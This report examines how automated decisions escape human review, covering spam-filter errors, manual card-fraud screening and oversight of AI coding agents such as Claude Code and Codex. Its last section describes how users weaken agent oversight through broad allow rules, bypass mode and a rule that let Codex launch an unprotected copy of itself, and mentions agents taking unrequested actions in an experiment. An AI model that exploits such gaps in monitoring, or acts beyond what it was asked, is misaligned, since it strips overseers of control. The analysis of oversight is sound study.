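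Many users welcomed the filtering. Verizon offered unfiltered accounts on request, but few customers took one. This supports the view that people stopped checking because it wasn't worth their time. However, they had no good way of knowing how much wanted mail they would lose. In 2005 an analyst at Ferris Research estimated that a typical user lost between one legitimate message every few months and five a week, a roughly sixtyfold range. A manager at Microsoft's Hotmail said the loss generally wasn't a huge issue in percentage terms.

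Email providers tend to publish more precise figures on the spam they miss than on the wanted mail they block. Google (2022) told election regulators that Gmail caught over 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If one in 100,000 of those blocked messages were wanted, Gmail would be hiding about 144,000 wanted messages a day, and the 99.9% figure could still be accurate.

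### Why lost mail stays hidden

Missed spam turns up in the inbox, where the recipient can report it with one click. When a filter blocks a wanted message, the recipient doesn't know to look for it, and the sender may assume the recipient isn't interested. A wrongly declined card payment is easier to notice because the customer is at the checkout when it happens.

This asymmetry can mislead a provider about its own filter. Suppose a filter lets through 100 spam messages and hides 10 wanted ones. Users report 30 of the spam messages and rescue one of the wanted ones. The provider sees 30 times as much missed spam as hidden wanted mail, when the true ratio is ten to one. If it tightens the filter in response, the filter seems to improve because complaints fall, even though more wanted messages are hidden. A provider can correct for this, but only with deliberate effort, such as delivering a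 random sample of suspected spam and seeing how users react.

### Verizon's blocking of European mail

On December 22, 2004, Verizon installed filters that refused mail from many large European providers, according to *Verizon blocks European e-mail* (2005) by EDRi, a European digital rights group. EDRi reported that Verizon was also blocking mail from China and New Zealand. Verizon denied blocking whole European countries and said it had cut off only a few Asian providers that sent nothing but spam.

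People discovered the problem indirectly. A London businessman got no reply from a Verizon customer, telephoned, and learned that his email hadn't arrived. A retired Lithuanian in Maryland, who usually got one or two messages a day from Lithuania, received none for weeks and missed several Christmas greetings. An Italian journalist tried at least three accounts before he and his correspondent in New York State set up a Yahoo group to talk to each other.

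They noticed that messages had suddenly stopped arriving, but none of them had examined a blocked message and judged it a mistake. If the filter had lost only one in twenty of the messages from Lithuania, the retired man would probably never have noticed.

Customers sued. Under the settlement that Verizon proposed in 2006, affected customers could claim $3.50 a month, up to $28, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Verizon Offers Refunds to Customers for Spam Filter Snafus* (2006). Their lawyer believed that Verizon blocked whole regions because its servers couldn't cope with the volume of mail before the holidays. Verizon denied this. Chief Marketer's *Verizon Settles Over Spam Blocking* reported that the company also agreed to change its blocking so that more legitimate mail got through. The claims covered mail from Europe between December 2004 and May 2005, so even this obvious fault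 may have lasted five months.

### Political email in Gmail

The second dispute began with an experiment in which Iqbal and colleagues opened 102 new accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and subscribed them to the mailing lists of American candidates in the 2020 election. The accounts received about 318,000 emails over five months. In accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam. Outlook's rates were 95.8% for Democratic emails and 75.4% for Republican ones.

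The gap in Gmail stayed above 40 percentage points when the researchers compared emails with similar topics or similar features, such as length and number of links. This doesn't show that the filter responded to party, because the researchers couldn't see how other Gmail users had treated the same senders. Google also objected that they hadn't examined whether senders had authenticated their mail. The researchers found no reason to think the bias was deliberate and suggested that the filters might have learned it from voters who marked campaign emails as spam. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that Republican emails may have looked more like spam.

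It isn't clear which of these decisions were errors. The accounts had signed up for every email, so none was spam in the sense of being unsolicited. But Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want, and many people no longer want fundraising emails they once signed up for.

Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (2023), which found no reason to believe that Google had made an illegal contribution to Democrats, because Google credibly claimed to filter for commercial reasons. The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The RNC wasn't a Gmail user, and the judges thought that giving Google a legal duty of care toward senders might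 deter useful filtering. Both decisions were about Google's legal obligations, so neither body had to work out how many wanted emails Gmail had sent to spam.

Outlook filtered out an even larger share of Republican emails than Gmail did, but the Republicans sued over Gmail's filtering. It became a scandal because of how Gmail treated Democratic emails in comparison. People have less clear grounds for complaint when a filter hides everyone's mail equally.

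In a later episode, senders found the problem in their own data. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports that on June 30, 2025, a Republican consulting firm told Google that Gmail was labeling emails from the fundraising platform WinRed as spam. Eleven weeks later, Google stopped using a blacklist that had wrongly flagged them. A study cited in the article estimated that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million, during this period and an earlier one that affected only Outlook. That is about $820 per donation, which seems high for a first gift online, so the total may be an overestimate. The drop in donations would still have been a useful warning, and only the senders could see it.

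### What replaced individual review

Providers now rely on user reports, sender authentication and appeals by senders to find and correct errors.

User reports are the closest to human review, since a person looks at a particular message and overrules the filter. People probably review only a tiny share of messages this way, but each report can affect how the filter treats other people's mail. To test how well such corrections work, Iqbal and colleagues moved everything in the spam folders of four Gmail accounts to the inbox every five days. After five rounds, Gmail sent 5.3% of Republican emails to spam, compared with 67.6% in the untouched accounts. Just reading the emails made almost no difference. Neither action had much effect in Outlook or Yahoo, so their users could check the spam folder diligently and still hardly change how the filter sorted their mail.

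Authentication lets a provider confirm that a message comes from the domain it claims. In one common method, SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. In another, DKIM, the sender adds a cryptographic signature. Authentication protects honest senders from impostors and gives each domain its own reputation. Spammers can authenticate too, so it doesn't show that anyone wants the mail.

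Senders can also appeal, but often with little success. In 2005, European providers that asked Verizon to exempt their servers succeeded only in part, and EDRi thought people who ran their own mail servers had no chance. Google now gives senders a dashboard that shows whether they meet its requirements, but it won't offer them mitigation if users report more than 0.3% of their mail as spam or if they haven't authenticated it.

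From September 2022 to January 2023, Google ran a pilot that let political campaigns avoid its usual spam filtering. This put more of the burden of filtering on users, as Doyle noted in *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides*. A new version began on September 8, 2026. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* that campaigns must pass identity checks and keep the share of their emails that users mark as spam below 0.3% over 14 days. Sources disagree about how much campaigns get in return. Cocito (2026), writing for a company that sells campaign software, says in *Gmail Verified Sender Program* that the program neither bypasses the filters nor guarantees a place in the inbox.

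Critics expect a flood of unwanted fundraising emails. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), a Democratic strategist calls the program a "VIP lane" for campaigns. But if more campaign mail reaches the inbox, more of the filter's errors will be visible. A campaign that sends a million emails would break the rules if more than 3,000 of them drew a complaint, whereas a million emails in the spam folder might draw no reaction.

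These substitutes work best for large organizations, which can track their response rates, hire consultants and sue. Someone who sends a single important email has no complaint rate to monitor, and Google's dashboard may leave out days when a domain sends little mail. If the filter wrongly marks that email as spam, the sender's best hope is still that the recipient checks the spam folder or that one of them calls the other.

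## Manual review in card-fraud screening

Online merchants and email providers have had cheap screening software for many years. People stopped reviewing most junk mail long ago, but they still review a substantial share of online card orders.

### From score to decision

When someone orders headphones online, the merchant's software checks the card's security code, compares the billing address with the bank's records, and looks at clues such as the device, the customer's past orders and the number of recent orders on the same card. A model or a set of rules turns these clues into a risk score. The merchant typically accepts orders with low scores, refuses those with high scores, and sends the rest to a person, who might look up the delivery address on a map or call the customer. In Visa's *Masters of Balance* (2019), based on a survey of nearly 2,800 fraud specialists, a review took 15 minutes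 on average, and 10 minutes at the 18% of organizations that Visa classed as leaders in fraud management.

If a fraudulent order gets through, the cardholder can dispute the charge and generally pays nothing. The bank then takes the money back from the merchant, who may already have shipped the goods. This reversal is called a chargeback. *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends* (Mattei and Inhofe, 2024) estimated that merchants would bear $28.8 billion of the $36 billion in online fraud losses in 2024, and banks the rest. Merchants can contest chargebacks, but they win only about 17% of those attributed to fraud, according to the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*.

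A merchant should review an order only if the review costs less than the expected cost of either accepting or refusing the order without one. Suppose accepting a fraudulent order costs the merchant $100, refusing a genuine one costs $30 in lost profit, and a review costs $9 (15 minutes at $36 an hour) and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability of fraud, accepting has an expected cost of 100p dollars and refusing has an expected cost of 30(1 − p) dollars. The merchant should accept the order if p is below 9%, refuse it if p is above 70%, and review it otherwise.

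For an order a fifth of the size, with losses of $20 and $6, a $9 review is never worth the money. An automatic decision costs at most $4.62 on average, which happens when the probability of fraud is about 23%. A better model also reduces review of the larger orders, even if these cutoffs stay the same, because it gives more of them a probability close to 0% or 100%.

### Review rates since 2013

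The longest record comes from surveys by CyberSource, a Visa subsidiary that sells fraud-screening software, which the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, later joined. Digital Commerce 360 reported the results for 2013 and 2015, and CyberSource's *Online Fraud Benchmark Report* (2017) covers a survey from autumn 2016. The table also uses Visa's 2019 report, Cybersource's *2021 Global Fraud Report* (2021) and *Global fraud and payments report 2022* (2022), Visa (2023), and the Merchant Risk Council's 2026 report, which includes figures for the previous two years. From 2017 on, the years in the table are publication years.

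| Year | Merchants surveyed | Orders that people reviewed | Reviewed orders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | US and Canada | 27% | not reported |
| 2015 | US and Canada | 29% | 82% |
| 2017 | US and Canada | 25% | 89% |
| 2019 | Global | 25% | 88% |
| 2021 | Global | 20% | 83% |
| 2022 | Global | 18% | 88% |
| 2023 | Global | 19% | 85% |
| 2024 | Global | 25% | not reported |
| 2025 | Global | 23% | 81% |
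| 2026 | Global | 21% | 82% |

(In a press release, CyberSource (2015) gave 27% as the figure from its 2015 report, with about 85% of reviewed orders accepted. That probably came from the earlier of the first two surveys.)

Merchants manually screened between 18% and 20% of orders from 2021 to 2023, 25% in 2024 and 21% in 2026. The Merchant Risk Council describes a slow but significant move away from manual screening, but the decline appears only if the series starts in 2024. The jump from 19% to 25% in one year seems too large to be a real change in merchants' behavior, and more likely reflects a change in the survey's sample or question.

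Other comparisons in the table are also uncertain. Visa warned against comparing its 2019 results with earlier ones because it had changed the sample and the method. The 2019 global figure is a median, and the median for North America was only 16%. The 2017 figure may cover only the 79% of businesses that did any manual review. If so, the average for all businesses was about 20%. According to Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, a separate edition of the same survey, the latest sample has more merchants from Europe and Latin America and fewer from North America and Asia-Pacific. Merchants in Europe and Latin America review fewer orders, so the change in the sample may explain part of the latest drop.

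The surveys also seem to give each merchant equal weight, however many orders it handles. Suppose nine small shops each receive 1,000 orders and review 41% of them, while one retailer receives a million orders and reviews 8%. The average merchant reviews 38% of its orders, but people review 8.3% of all orders. If the biggest merchants review the smallest share of their orders, the share of the world's online orders that people review is well below the figures in the table.

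All of these figures are merchants' own estimates, and some of their other answers are hard to believe. Typical spending on fraud management supposedly rose from 2% of online revenue in 2019 to 10% in 2021, which few retailers could afford. Visa's *2024 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* put merchants' losses to payment fraud at about 3% of revenue, whereas Mattei and Inhofe put them at 0.25% for midsize and large American and British merchants. The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain a twelvefold gap.

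Still, manual review probably didn't collapse, even though most merchants wanted less of it. In 2021, 65% planned to reduce or eliminate it, and in 2023, 63% planned to. Reviewers and related staff accounted for 36% of fraud-management spending in 2021, so merchants had a reason to cut back.

### Large and small merchants

In the 2015 survey, retailers with at least $100 million in annual online revenue reviewed 8% of their orders, while those with less than $5 million reviewed 41%. A year later the figures were 8% and 47%.

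Order volume helps explain why small merchants review a larger share of their orders than large ones do. If each review takes ten minutes, a shop that gets ten orders a day can review four of them in 40 minutes. A retailer with ten million orders a year would need about 360 full-time reviewers to review 41% of them, and about 70 to review 8%. The retailer can also spread the cost of good software over far more orders.

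This pattern had nearly disappeared by 2026, when small merchants reviewed 21% of orders, midsize ones 24% and large ones 20%. Small merchants may have acquired better software, or the global survey may reach different kinds of companies. But members of the Merchant Risk Council, most of which are large merchants, reviewed 8% of orders, compared with 22% at other large companies. Only 0.3% of the orders that members accepted turned out to be fraudulent, compared with 4.0% at the other large companies.

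A merchant can therefore have little fraud with little human review. That doesn't show that cutting review reduces fraud, because only 52 members answered the question about screening, and members differ from other large companies in where they operate and what they sell. Members also screen 83% of orders with software, compared with 52% at the other large companies.

Across all merchants in the 2026 survey, software screened 54% of orders and people screened 21%. If respondents understood the question, at least a quarter of orders got neither kind of check. Some of those may be small purchases or orders from familiar customers, but the survey has no breakdown of them.

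### What an 82% acceptance rate means

CyberSource took the 82% acceptance rate in 2015 as a sign that merchants were reviewing more orders than necessary. The company sells software that replaces reviewers, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the acceptance rate. In the headphones example, an order with a 10% chance of fraud is worth reviewing even though the reviewer will accept it nine times out of ten.

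If the reviewers' refusals are all correct, an 18% refusal rate means merchants pay for about five and a half reviews to stop one fraud. At $9 per review, that is about $50, so review saves money only if a typical fraud would cost more than that. Small shops that review nearly half their orders probably waste some of those reviews, but an average acceptance rate can't show how many.

The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether manual review is just a formality. Most reviewers accept less than 100% of flagged orders, so they aren't simply approving everything, but they may be refusing the wrong orders. Suppose 18 of 100 flagged orders are fraudulent. A perfect reviewer refuses those 18 and accepts the other 82. A reviewer who refuses 18 orders at random also accepts 82, but stops only about three frauds and turns away about 15 genuine customers.

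To tell these reviewers apart, a merchant would need to know how many accepted orders led to chargebacks and how many refused orders were genuine. None of these surveys reports reviewers' detection rate. In Asia-Pacific, the share of reviewed orders that merchants refused rose from 7% in 2019 to 23% in 2021, then fell to 12% in 2022. The rise might reflect a surge of fraud during the pandemic, more nervous reviewers, or a different set of respondents.

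Sensible caution seems the best explanation for much of this review. Ten or fifteen minutes is long enough for a real investigation. Fraud is also much more common among flagged orders than among all orders, so reviewers should be less likely to miss it merely because it is rare. However, Mattei and Inhofe reported that merchants had become more selective about which orders they sent to reviewers, and that reviewers approved a much smaller share as a result. If that's right, earlier reviewers spent a lot of time on orders that software could have accepted.

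### How many alerts people can examine

A fraud team can examine only a limited number of alerts each day, and this limit changes what makes a fraud model good.

Suppose a merchant gets 100,000 orders a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent orders and 1% of the genuine ones, producing 180 correct alerts and 998 false ones. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours and spend ten minutes per alert can examine 480 of the 1,178. If they pick alerts at random, they find about 73 frauds. If the model ranks all 180 flagged frauds among the 480 riskiest alerts, they could find every one. For this team, the ranking at the top of the list matters more than accuracy over all 100,000 orders.

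The limit also affects what the model learns. When developers retrain it, they need examples of orders that they know to be fraudulent or genuine, and these arrive in different ways:

- **Reviewed orders** get a verdict within a day or so, but they are a small and unusually suspicious group.
- **Orders accepted without review** get one only through a chargeback or the lack of one. Visa noted that it can take months to collect enough chargebacks to judge a change in the rules.
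- **Refused orders** never lead to a chargeback, so a mistaken refusal looks just like a correct one.

A model that learns mainly from reviewers' verdicts gets better at separating fraud from genuine orders among the suspicious ones, but learns little about orders that look ordinary. If thieves find a method that gets low risk scores, reviewers won't see those orders, and the model may treat them as genuine until the chargebacks arrive. If the model wrongly refuses every order from one neighborhood, chargebacks won't correct the error, because refused orders don't produce any. A genuine order that a reviewer refuses may also be recorded as fraud, and training on that record raises the risk scores of similar customers.

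Even chargebacks are imperfect evidence of fraud. In the 2026 survey, merchants believed that 17% of disputes filed as fraud came from customers who had made the purchase themselves. Some of those customers want free goods, while others don't recognize the charge on their statement.

The most direct remedy is a control group, in which the merchant accepts some orders it believes are fraudulent and waits to see which lead to chargebacks. This is like an email provider delivering a sample of suspected spam, but it costs more. If a merchant accepts 100 headphone orders that each have a 70% chance of being fraudulent, it can expect to lose $7,000 on the fraudulent ones and make $900 on the rest. 16% of American and 24% of British merchants that tracked false declines did this.

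### False declines

A false decline is a genuine order refused because of suspected fraud. The customer notices at once, but the merchant usually doesn't learn of the mistake unless the customer complains or tries again, and it isn't billed for the lost sale.

Mattei and Inhofe estimated that false declines amount to 1.51% of online sales, or nearly $175 billion worldwide in 2024. That is six times their estimate of merchants' fraud losses for the same year, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because a merchant loses only the profit on a lost sale. At profit margins of 10% to 20%, the total loss would be between $17 billion and $35 billion, roughly the same as the loss from fraud. Some customers also succeed on a second attempt, so merchants don't lose those sales.

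Merchants tend to underestimate their false decline rate. Mattei and Inhofe asked merchants for their rate and then calculated it from data the merchants supplied. Only 12% of merchants thought their rate was 3% or higher, but the calculated rate was above 3% for 44% of them. The most common way to spot false declines is to look for customers who try again successfully, which misses everyone who gives up.

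The industry surveys don't seem to measure the same thing from year to year. In 2015, 70% of merchants that tracked false declines believed that up to 10% of the orders they refused were genuine. Since merchants refused 2.8% of orders on average, this estimate implies that false declines were at most about 0.3% of all orders. In 2026, 65% of merchants put their false decline rate between 2% and 10%, and another 13% put it above 10%, although the average merchant refused only 5.2% of its orders. False declines can't outnumber refusals, so many respondents were probably giving a share of refused orders, or guessing.

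These estimates count what merchants lose, but the refused customer also loses time and may miss out on the purchase. Suppose a false decline costs the headphone buyer the equivalent of $20, on top of the merchant's $30. A merchant that counts only its own loss refuses orders automatically once the probability of fraud reaches 70%. If it also counted the customer's loss, it would send orders between 70% and 82% to a person instead.

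### Whether visible losses kept people reviewing

Manual review may have lasted partly because each missed fraud causes a visible loss. A chargeback identifies the order and the amount, and the money usually comes from the company that accepted the order. Companies can't easily ignore these losses once they grow. A finance manager at a Canadian travel company told Visa's researchers that the company had accepted fraud as a minor cost and took it seriously only after losses quadrupled in one year and doubled in the next.

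The explanation also predicts that merchants will watch missed fraud more closely than false declines. In the survey from autumn 2016, 62% of merchants named the chargeback rate as one of their top three measures of fraud management. Merchants have much better information about fraud than about the customers they wrongly refuse. Still, in Mattei and Inhofe's survey, 36% of American merchants gave priority to minimizing false declines or maximizing sales, nearly as many as the 40% that gave priority to minimizing fraud losses. Manual review helps with both goals, because it lets a merchant approve a sale that a cautious program would refuse.

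Visible losses are a better explanation for why merchants check orders at all than for why they use people to do it. A $100 chargeback hurts a small shop at least as much as a large retailer, which fits the higher review rates at small shops in 2015. But large retailers had equally clear records of their losses and still left 92% of orders to software. They had enough orders to make automation worthwhile and the money to build or buy good tools. Limited software is therefore a rival explanation for the small shops' higher rates.

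Some manual review has little to do with fraud losses. In the survey for the 2022 report, 19% of merchants planned to use it only for specific business policies, such as limiting each customer to one PlayStation 5.

Review might also have lasted because merchants often have hours before they ship a parcel, whereas a spam filter has to deal with a message quickly. The evidence is mixed. In Visa's 2019 report, the median food or restaurant business reviewed 15% of orders, compared with 25% for sellers of physical goods, which fits this explanation. But sellers of digital goods, whose customers often expect instant delivery, reviewed 30%.

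A better test would compare the same merchants before and after someone else takes over the losses. Adopting 3-D Secure, a service in which the card's issuer verifies the buyer, is close to that change because it can shift liability for fraud from the merchant to the issuer. Merchants listed sending fewer orders to manual review among its main benefits. That fits the explanation, but 3-D Secure also makes fraud less likely, which would reduce review even if the merchant remained liable.

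Outsourcing may provide a cleaner test of whether visible losses sustain review. In 2023 about three-quarters of the merchants in Mattei and Inhofe's survey paid another company to manage fraud, but all of them kept the liability. Among those that outsourced, 61% of American and 52% of British merchants thought they were likely to hand over liability too within two years. If visible losses do sustain review, those merchants should then stop checking orders, and any remaining review should move to the company that covers the losses. That company would have a strong reason to stop fraudulent orders but little reason to avoid rejecting genuine ones, unless its fee depended on the orders it approved.

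## What usage logs show about oversight of AI agents

Companies that make AI agents can count how often users review an agent's actions, because the software that requests a user's permission also records the response. This makes their data more exact than that of merchants, who can only estimate how many orders their staff review. Most published counts come from Anthropic and cover its coding agent, Claude Code.

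### How an agent asks for permission

When a programmer tells Claude Code to fix a failing test in Manual mode, the default until August 2026, the agent can read the project's files without approval. Before most edits, commands and network connections, it stops and shows the proposed action, which the programmer approves or refuses.

Anthropic's documentation describes several ways to get fewer of these prompts:

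- An allow rule lets one type of command run without asking. Some rules are much broader than they look. A rule that allows all Python commands allows almost anything, since a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger.
- In accept-edits mode, the agent changes the project's files without asking, and the user can look at the changes later.
- In plan mode, the agent writes a plan before it changes anything. The user can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out without further prompts.
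- In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user.
- In bypass mode, nearly everything runs, and neither a person nor a model checks it.

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where commands can normally change only the project's files and can't reach the internet. Codex sends an approval request when an action has to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, the request goes to the user or, in Auto-review, to a second model. A user can also set approvals to "never", and then there are no requests to review.

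### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

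Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step but don't necessarily give up oversight, because they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

Interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching what an agent does. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user message set off about ten actions on average. At that rate, a user who interrupts 9% of turns interrupts about once every 110 actions. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. Users gave missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of them, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the users had enough help to continue alone. An interruption shows that a user was paying attention at that moment, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

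The comparison may also overstate how much individual people change. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five or more a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more inclined to use auto-approval from the start. Others may have always disliked the prompts but taken a while to find the setting.

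Experience and reliability explain these changes at least as well as price does. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October and over 45 minutes in January, though the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns grew steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may also have been learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs.

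*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides an independent comparison, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and pushed back in 45.7%, for instance by correcting the agent or reporting that its work had failed. Many were clearly checking results, even if they weren't approving each action. But developers who publish their logs are early adopters and may take more care than most, since strangers can read what they do.

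Over eight months, the share of these sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code the developer kept rose from under 20% to over 50%. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in such sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the agent did better work or that people looked at it less closely.

### Simple and complex tasks

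For its February study, Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built through its API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible.

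The 73% figure for calls with human involvement is an upper bound. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's check found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a customer's complaint that a refund bot is processing contains a human's words even if nobody is supervising the bot.

Anthropic found that a person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The hypothesis that cheap inference leaves small tasks unreviewed would predict the opposite pattern.

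Anthropic suggests two reasons. Approving every step becomes impractical when a job has many steps, and complex jobs may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Anthropic couldn't test the second explanation because it can't tell how experienced its API customers are.

The sample also leaves out many of the smallest tasks. An email sorter makes no tool calls, so it doesn't count as an agent in this study. The 87% applies to simple jobs that people give to agents, many of them in programming, where someone is often sitting at the screen, so it is weak evidence about the cheap background calls that the hypothesis is mainly about.

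The result also depends on what counts as a decision. An agent writing a compiler has one big task but makes thousands of small choices, such as what to name things, which file to change and which command to run next. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. If cheaper inference leads people to hand over longer jobs, agents will make many more of these small choices. The hypothesis therefore fits the evidence on agents better if it is about individual actions rather than whole tasks.

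### Complexity and stakes

A task's complexity doesn't determine its stakes. If an agent writes a bad compiler, its owner can throw the compiler away, but one short command can delete a customer database. The gap between 87% and 67% therefore doesn't show whether people supervise dangerous actions more or less than harmless ones.

Anthropic separately had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk, meaning the harm an error could do, and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent acted on its own instead of following explicit instructions. The table shows average scores for some of the groups of similar calls that Anthropic listed as especially high in risk or autonomy.

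| Task | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Watching email and alerting people to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Routine checks of a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

People seem to give agents less autonomy when the stakes are high. Anthropic's chart of all the groups is better evidence for this than a list like this one. The list would look much the same if risk and autonomy were unrelated, because a task needs to be extreme on only one of them to be included. The chart has few groups with both high risk and high autonomy, though there are some, and Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest were security tests, not real work. Some of the ratings are also debatable. A risk score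 of 2.2 seems low for an agent that trades with someone's money, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of irreversible actions that had no human involved, which would be the most useful figure. About 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or roughly 8,000, were irreversible. If people were as likely to be involved in those as in any other action, about 2,200 had no human involved. Most were probably minor, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

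Developers say they pay more attention when an action could do damage. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights.

A second, less reassuring survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types without close review more often than the others did. They may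 use agents more, or rely on later safety tests to catch mistakes, but working on a dangerous system didn't seem to make them more careful with approval prompts.

### Prompts and plans

By mid-2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But they rejected 39% of plans, according to Anthropic.

As with card orders, a high approval rate doesn't prove that review is a formality, because most requests are probably harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review in Codex approves an even larger share, about 99% of the actions it examines, and boredom isn't a plausible explanation for a model's approvals. The experiment in which Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands is much better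 evidence that review had become a formality.

The comparison with plans is also less striking than it looks, because rejecting a plan differs from rejecting a command. In Claude Code, refusing a plan keeps the agent in plan mode and lets the user explain what to change. Many of the 39% were presumably asking for a better plan, not reacting to a danger they had found.

Still, reviewing plans has advantages. A plan usually comes up once in a job, it is written in ordinary language, and the user knows best whether it matches what they want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. *Hedwig* (2026), a study of how coding agents could adjust their own autonomy, found that 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key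 milestones. But approving a sensible plan doesn't prevent the agent from running a dangerous command later.

Many users had also set rules that let commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written at least one rule allowing shell commands (text commands to the operating system), and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had nearly as broad rules, such as one allowing Python. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all command-line users, in which case almost half allowed practically any command, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter did.

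A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Neither a person nor a second model checked most actions in those sessions, so they are clearer evidence of lost review than the approval rate is.

OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff, according to Trębacz and colleagues. A sizable minority of users had allowed all Python commands to run outside the sandbox. One had written a rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with protections turned off.

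People probably set such a rule to avoid approving the same harmless test twenty times a day, and don't think of it as a decision to stop reviewing dangerous commands. But it also covers commands they have never seen. Writing rules in advance may be a poor way to set limits even when people think about it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. User-written rules blocked fewer of the agent's unrequested actions than either approving each action or automated review did.

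Surveys describe how people say they respond when the prompts appear. In Salerno and colleagues' sample, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, but for any single type, most didn't report doing so often.

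### When the machine check became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview in March, and it became available to all users in July. On August 14 it became the starting mode for new sessions on most subscription plans, and later versions of Claude Code extended this to every plan. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those subscription plans. Exceptions include organizations with special settings for American health-privacy law, which still start in Manual mode.

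The check is designed to cost little to run. File reads and edits inside the project skip it. For most other actions, a model first gives a one-word verdict on whether to block, leaning toward blocking. The model reasons through the case only if that verdict is to block, and almost all of its input is already cached. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first step flagged 8.5% of the actions, and 0.4% remained blocked after the second. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

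In August Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the tokens that the machine check uses, though some other accounts may still pay for them. Anthropic says developers are prompted to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Reading 200 prompts at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes.

This is a clear case of machine checks replacing people. Cheap inference probably made it possible, since few companies would check nearly every command for free if the checks cost much. But Anthropic's stated reasons were safety and longer uninterrupted work, not price. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

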